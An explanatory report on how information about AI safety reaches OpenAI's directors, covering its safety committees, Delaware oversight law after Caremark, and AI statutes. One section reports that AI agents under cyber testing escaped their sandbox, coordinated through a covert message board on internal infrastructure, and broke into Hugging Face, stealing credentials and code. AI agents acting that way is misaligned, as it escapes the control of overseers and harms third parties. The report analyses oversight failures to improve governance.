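Staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, to learn the most it can do. If the results are unclear, the SAG can ask human experts to investigate further. The SAG may then recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose better ones.

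OpenAI must also have safeguards for critical models during development. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused a significant number of research jobs involving Astra until they met a stricter security standard. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached this level, and was now improvising the safeguards. OpenAI had at least slowed down, but the directors had no published standard for judging whether the new safeguards were enough.

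The only document in the table that goes to the directors is management's briefing. The regular technical reports promised in 2024 may contain more, but OpenAI did not say who writes them. Under the 2023 rules, if the SAG recommended a month's delay and the chief executive overruled it, the directors would have received the SAG's advice when he did. Under the 2025 rules, they would learn of the disagreement if management included it in the briefing, a member of the safety staff mentioned it, or someone on the SSC asked. The SSC could address this by asking for the SAG's recommendation on every release, and may already do so.

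### Delays that the SSC has requested

The best public evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in Musk's suit on 12 May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes him from the transcript: "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay." Kolter added that the committee had often asked for more information or data before its final review, that this had also delayed models, and that nobody had resisted.

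Kolter testified under oath about decisions he had taken part in, so his account is more reliable than most of the evidence about the DSB. He had some interest in presenting his committee as effective, but a false number would have been easy to disprove from OpenAI's own records. His account also shows that the SSC does a final review of at least some models before release, and that OpenAI has waited for the review to finish.

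In the quoted passage, he did not name the models or give dates or reasons. The delays could have lasted a day or a month. The requests for more data are encouraging, because they suggest that the SSC's members do more than accept what management tells them. They also suggest that management's first briefing often left out something the committee wanted, which might have been a detail nobody could have predicted or evidence that management should have included.

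### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them internally. The one chiefly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to offer to the public. The incident did not involve a release, but the SSC, unlike the DSB, oversees how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them.

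The models were running as agents, so they could take actions such as writing and executing code. OpenAI was testing them with ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and had put them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet.

The agents got out onto the internet through flaws they found in Artifactory, a service that OpenAI ran to supply them with software. They also used it to leave messages for one another. Many were stuck, as the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Some agents guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on its servers, took credentials and copied private code. About 1,200 agents used the message board and around 700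 joined the attack, according to figures that Not For Private Gain cites from OpenAI's report and an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research.

OpenAI had several earlier warnings, which it described in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using a message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | The incident leaders in July did not know how significant this was |
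| 27 June | An agent test was behind a scan of the internal network, and was using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory | Staff took it offline and rebuilt it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A new alert revealed suspicious activity in OpenAI's systems | Staff began stopping the test |
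| 20 July | Credentials taken by the agents matched those stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI informed Hugging Face |

Information was already getting lost below the directors. Responders saw the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI wrote in the technical report that on 5 and 6 July the leaders handling the Artifactory incident did not understand that the message board existed or why it mattered. They blocked the flaws they knew about and let the tests resume. Agents were back on the internet the next day. Executives had not recognised the pattern, so they could not have warned the directors about it.

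### When the directors learned of it

The SSC knew about the incident by 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) announced the break-in and said it was regularly briefing the committee on new security controls and their effects. OpenAI had found the link to Hugging Face only on 20 July, so it must have told the SSC about that link within about a day. "Regularly" doesn't quite fit so short a period, but it may have described what OpenAI intended to do.

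On 24 July a spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and under the SSC's oversight (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). Four days later OpenAI said it would take the completed review to the SSC and the SAG.

It is much less clear whether the directors heard about the earlier warnings. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly when it first told any director about the agents' behaviour, or whether the SSC knew of the compromise on 5 July. Not For Private Gain also reported in September that this was unknown, and asked OpenAI to explain in its first annual report on its mission how it had informed the committee. That November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable. The suit may bring out internal messages that settle the question, as Musk's suit did for some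 events in 2022 and 2023.

One can reasonably argue that nobody needed to tell the directors on 27 June. ExploitGym is designed to make models attack things, so an alert about an attack during the test could look like a sign that the test was working. Directors also cannot follow every alert.

The case is much weaker for 5 July. By then staff knew that the models had taken over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, far outside their assigned task. Restarting the tests two days later was the kind of safety decision the SSC exists to oversee. A short notice would have let its members ask whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before. Someone in the company had, in May, and the question might have connected the two reports six days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

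Monitoring the tests could have been a quicker way to prevent the attack than telling the SSC. OpenAI has software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running the software on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Part-time directors could hardly have acted that quickly, but they could have asked why OpenAI was not monitoring its riskiest tests.

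No published rule clearly required such a notice. The section on safety incidents in the May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for telling the "appropriate internal teams" and, where the law requires it, outside authorities, but does not mention the directors. OpenAI's unpublished response plan may be more specific.

After the break-in, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a problem, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. For the most serious alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These changes address the failures of May and June. OpenAI says the SAG and the SSC have reviewed the fixes, but its list of changes to incident response does not include a deadline for notifying the SSC.

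### Outside assessors

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. The two organisations published their own report on 26 August, so the directors could read an account of the incident that OpenAI's management had not written.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to place assessors inside the company, which made this kind of access less dependent on a crisis. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and can publish its findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

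These assessors are in a far better position than Labenz was in 2022. A director can also learn of a problem from their published reports, even if nobody at the company mentions it. But a report may come out only after the launch, and OpenAI may redact the most important passage. The company would have little reason to withhold the full report from the SSC before a release.

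## What law and safety rules require directors to be told

In 2022 no published rule required OpenAI's managers to tell the directors about a launch. The nonprofit was a Delaware corporation, and Delaware courts expect directors themselves to arrange for important information to reach them. Stockholders can sue directors who never tried. Recent AI rules mostly put duties on companies, and only a few of those duties involve telling directors anything.

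### From Caremark to Boeing

The duty takes its name from Caremark, a health care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. It paid doctors for consulting and research, and some of those doctors sent it patients on public insurance. Federal law forbids paying for such referrals. In August 1994 a federal grand jury indicted the company, and stockholders sued the directors on the company's behalf, which is called a derivative suit. Caremark later pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all, which the stockholders wanted to recover from the directors.

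In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run a "corporate system of espionage" against their own staff. Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, read that decision narrowly. Directors may assume employees are honest unless they have grounds to suspect deception. But they must also try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system they consider adequate, though they can decide how detailed it should be. They are liable only for "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as never trying to set up a reporting system.

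Allen, who headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, wrote this while approving a settlement, so he did not decide any disputed facts. He thought the claims against Caremark's directors were extremely weak because the company had an internal audit plan, an ethics manual and a confidential hotline.

Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court adopted his standard in *Stone v. Ritter*, a case about AmSouth, a bank whose staff had failed to report suspicious accounts. Two fraudsters had used a Tennessee branch to handle money from more than forty investors, and at least one employee suspected them. AmSouth paid $50 million in fines and penalties, and regulators criticised its board's oversight. But Holland (2006) found that the directors were not personally liable, even if employees had failed to pass on what they knew, because the bank had a real reporting system. It had a compliance department of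 19 people, whose head presented to the board every year, and a committee of directors oversaw the compliance programme each quarter.

Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker, allegedly had nothing comparable. In 2015 three people died in an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, that investigators linked to its products. Tests had been finding listeria in its plants since 2013. Managers received the results, but board minutes recorded "no board-level discussion" of them, according to the ruling, as quoted in the American Agricultural Law Association's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*. The suit alleged that no protocol required managers to report food safety problems to the directors and that the directors had no schedule for discussing them, according to *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout* (Spivey, Phillips and Pryor,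 2019).

A lower court dismissed the suit, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it in June 2019 in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell argued that it had complied with food regulations. The court replied that nominal compliance did not imply that the directors had a system for monitoring food safety, which was "essential and mission critical" to the business (Frawley, Frumkin and Veeraraghavan, 2019, *Bad Faith Monitoring on Food Safety Issues*). The law firm Mayer Brown (2019) contrasted Blue Bell with AmSouth, whose directors had set up a system that let them periodically check compliance.

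Boeing's directors received plenty of information, but little of it was about whether the aircraft were safe. Stockholders sued after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, summarised their allegations, which a judge takes as true at this stage of a case. None of the board's five committees was responsible for aircraft safety. An internal Safety Review Board handled employees' concerns, but it worked through middle managers and had no link to the directors. In the summer of 2018 an engineer at the 737 factory wrote that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft, and the directors did not hear about that either.

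The first crash killed 189 people. A week later, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the directors that the company believed the fleet was safe. The Wall Street Journal then reported that Boeing had not told pilots about new flight-control software, which investigators later identified as the cause of the crash. One director forwarded a news summary to Muilenburg, who told the board that the article was "categorically false".

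Zurn let the claim against the directors proceed on the grounds that they had no reporting system for aircraft safety and had ignored a warning. The case never went to trial because the board agreed to settle for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*.

### The test and how hard it is to meet

A court deciding whether directors are liable for poor oversight works through roughly these steps:

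1. Did the directors make a good-faith attempt to set up a reporting system? If they made none at all, the court can go straight to step 3.
2. If they had a system, did they consciously fail to monitor it, or ignore a serious warning?
3. Did they know that they were failing in their duty?
4. Did their failure cause the company's loss?

Knowledge is the hardest part to prove. Careless directors, even grossly careless ones, usually do not have to pay damages, because Delaware lets companies protect them. The protection does not cover bad faith, so a stockholder has to show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. The claim belongs to the company, so the complaint must first explain in detail why the board itself cannot be trusted to decide whether to sue. The plaintiff in Blue Bell's case did this by first using a legal right to inspect company records, which showed what was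 missing from the minutes.

Since 2019, more of these suits have survived motions to dismiss, and some have ended in settlements. According to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026), a suit over suspicious opioid shipments by the drug distributor Cencora settled for $111 million, and one over Meta's handling of a data scandal settled for $190 million. Blue Bell's directors were the first to defend an oversight claim at trial, in February and March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors "highly probable", although the court had seemed skeptical of their testimony about the company's reporting. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

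A second suit against Boeing shows how much a working system helps directors. In January 2024 a door plug blew out of a Boeing aircraft because workers had removed the bolts for a repair, hadn't recorded it and hadn't put them back. The stockholders pointed to reports that had warned the board about suppliers, inexperienced workers and poor quality control. But the judge, again Zurn, dismissed the suit in August 2026 (Skadden, *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, 2026). The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) commented that liability is rare where board committees receive reports on critical risks, respond appropriately and document what they did.

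### How far the duty reached OpenAI's directors

Delaware's corporation statute covers nonprofits as well as businesses. Allen based the duty partly on the section that puts a corporation under its board's direction, so his reasoning should apply to nonprofit directors too. But the leading cases all involve businesses, and OpenAI in 2022 differed from Blue Bell and Boeing in ways that would have made a suit difficult.

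The nonprofit had no stockholders who could sue its directors. State attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court if directors neglect their duties, but none appears to have done so over the releases of 2022 and 2023. An attorney general has less reason than a stockholder to seek money from the directors, and might prefer to negotiate changes in how the charity is run, as California's and Delaware's did in 2025.

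It is also unclear what law OpenAI would have broken. Allen wrote about losses caused by breaking legal standards, and food and aircraft makers have many to follow. In 2022 no American statute required a safety review before the release of a language model. Skipping the DSB might have breached a contract at most. The strongest counterargument is that the *Marchand* court looked beyond regulations to what was critical for the business, and safety was central to OpenAI's mission, as David Schizer testified at Musk's trial. A court could accept that argument, but doing so would extend directors' duty.

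Finally, the plaintiff would have to show that OpenAI suffered a loss. ChatGPT made OpenAI far more valuable, and the test in India seems to have cost it very little. A nonprofit's mission can be harmed without any financial loss, but that harm is hard to measure.

### A board that reads about a launch in the press

Directors who learn from the news that their company has launched a product would not be liable for that alone, because even a good reporting system sometimes fails. A court would ask what reporting they had arranged beforehand. If they had never scheduled a discussion of releases, and the company's safety reviewers had no way to reach them, their position would be rather like that of Blue Bell's directors.

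OpenAI's position in November 2022 was less clear-cut. No known procedure brought the DSB's decisions to the directors, just as Boeing's Safety Review Board had no link to Boeing's directors. But OpenAI's outside directors had seen a demonstration of GPT-4, and Altman had emailed them about a planned open model. They received some information about safety and releases, though apparently only when managers chose to send it. Boeing's directors also heard from management occasionally, and Zurn still let the case against them proceed. AmSouth's directors were much safer because they received reports every quarter and every year, regardless of whether management wanted to send them.

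The directors' state of mind would matter most. A director who wrongly assumes that managers will mention an important launch has probably made an honest mistake. That assumption is harder to defend after the director has learned of a launch from Twitter. If the board then did nothing and a second launch surprised it, a plaintiff could argue that the directors knew their system did not work. The legal risk therefore depends heavily on how directors respond to the first surprise, and the law encourages responses like Helen Toner's later request for the DSB's documents.

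### A board that is told something false

Suppose the directors ask whether the review panel has approved three features, and the chief executive wrongly tells them that it has. The directors have a source of information and have used it. Allen wrote that no reporting system can rule out that directors will "sometimes be misled". They can rely on the answer unless they have grounds for suspicion.

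The chief executive would be in a worse position. Officers also owe duties of loyalty, and one who knowingly deceives the board about a safety approval has probably breached them. A claim would be much weaker if the officer had misunderstood the panel's decision.

The directors' protection lasts only until they have reason to doubt what they are told. Boeing's chief executive assured its directors that the newspaper was wrong, but an aircraft had already crashed, and his assurance did not get the suit dismissed. Similarly, a director who finds that the panel approved only one of three features has reason to doubt the person who described them, and would be unwise to accept the next reported approval without seeing the document.

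The law treats these boards differently because directors can control whether a system exists but not whether somebody lies to them. Holding directors liable for a well-concealed lie would punish people who had done their job, and it would push boards towards the "espionage" that the Delaware court rejected in 1963. Allen also argued that a test that makes liability hard to prove helps stockholders, because good candidates will be more willing to serve.

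His argument is reasonable on personal liability, but it leaves a gap in safety because a board can meet the legal standard even if all its information comes from the chief executive. Relying on such a system in good faith protects directors from lawsuits but makes the public no safer than if the directors had been told nothing. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told Bloomberg Law that the Blue Bell ruling might set the standard so high that it "has no real bite".

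### What AI laws send to directors

The Caremark duty leaves directors to design their own reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets more specific rules for large frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most computationally demanding models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must give their safety staff an anonymous way to report a serious danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. They must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, but need not share a report with an officer or director whom it accuses of wrongdoing.

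The exception addresses the kind of fear that led Ilya Sutskever to send his 2023 memo as a disappearing email. Under SB 53, an employee on the safety staff could report a concern through an official channel, and the company would not have to show the report to the executive named in it.

But the channel covers only a small part of what directors might want to know. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Neither Sydney's insults to users in India nor the launch of ChatGPT would have come close to that threshold. Nathan Labenz could not have used the channel in 2022 because it protects employees and he was a volunteer. The channel also depends on someone filing a report, so directors receive nothing if everyone involved thinks a problem is routine.

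The timing rule is also loose. A company that shares its reports on 1 April and then on 30 September has shared them once in each quarter, but six months apart. At OpenAI, agents were using an unauthorised message board by late May 2026 and began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July. An employee's report in May might have reached the directors before the attack or more than two months after it began, depending on when the company chose to share it.

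SB 53 also forbids large developers to make materially false statements about whether they are following their own safety frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This rule might apply to a false statement about approval status, but it is unclear whether a chief executive's remark to the company's own directors would count as a statement by the company.

The European Union's rules focus more on who supervises whom. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out commitments for developers of the most capable models. The code is voluntary (Latham & Watkins, *EU AI Act*, 2025), but it helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all signed it.

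One commitment requires a developer to divide responsibility for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from its models, between four jobs:

- **Oversight.** Someone supervises how the company assesses and reduces the risks. This job can go to a committee of the "management body in its supervisory function", which in an American company means the board of directors, or to another suitable independent body.
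- **Ownership.** Executives in charge of research or products manage the risks that their work creates.
- **Support and monitoring.** A different executive, who does not run research or products, helps them and checks on them.
- **Assurance.** Internal auditors, and outside ones where appropriate, tell the supervising body whether the company's processes are adequate.

Under the code, auditors would report to the supervising body on whether the safety process worked, so directors serving on it would not depend entirely on the executives who wanted to launch. OpenAI's directors had no such arrangement in 2022. But directors would learn only about the process in general, and the commitment does not entitle them to notice of each release. By contrast, a company that signs the code must send the European Commission's AI Office a safety report on each covered model. A company could also assign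 oversight to an outside council, and its own directors might then hear very little.

Latham & Watkins warned that the code's detailed instructions on compliance and audit structures may conflict with how companies already divide responsibility. That is a fair concern for a company with an established system, but where directors had to ask for documents, the instructions would be meant to change some existing practices.

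Laws in New York and Illinois focus on informing the state and the public. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Directors would be wise to insist on hearing about incidents at least as quickly as the state does. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). An audit gives directors an opinion that management did not write, but an annual one comes too late to inform a decision about next week's launch.

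### What other developers promise their directors

Companies can promise more than the law requires, and in 2025 they differed a good deal in what they promised to send to directors.

| Policy | Who decides on release | What directors receive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025 | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | The decision, the report on the model's capabilities, and comments from inside and outside the company | Before release |
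| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025 | Internal governance bodies | No set document | No set time |
| Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, 2025 | Executive officers or their delegates | No set document, though a board committee gets regular reports on responsible AI | Not tied to releases |

Anthropic's promise was the strongest. Its directors, and the independent trust that helps choose them, were to receive both the executives' decision and the underlying report, so they could check the decision against the report. Anthropic overhauled the policy in February 2026 and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, so the 2025 wording may not reflect its current practice.

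The directors of Microsoft and of Alphabet, the parent company of Google and Google DeepMind, oversee everything from advertising to office software, so it makes some sense for specialists to decide on individual models. But this means those directors could be as surprised by a release as OpenAI's directors were by ChatGPT.

Even Anthropic's 2025 rule might not have prevented that surprise. It required a full assessment mainly for models notably more capable than earlier ones, and ChatGPT ran on a model family that was already on sale.
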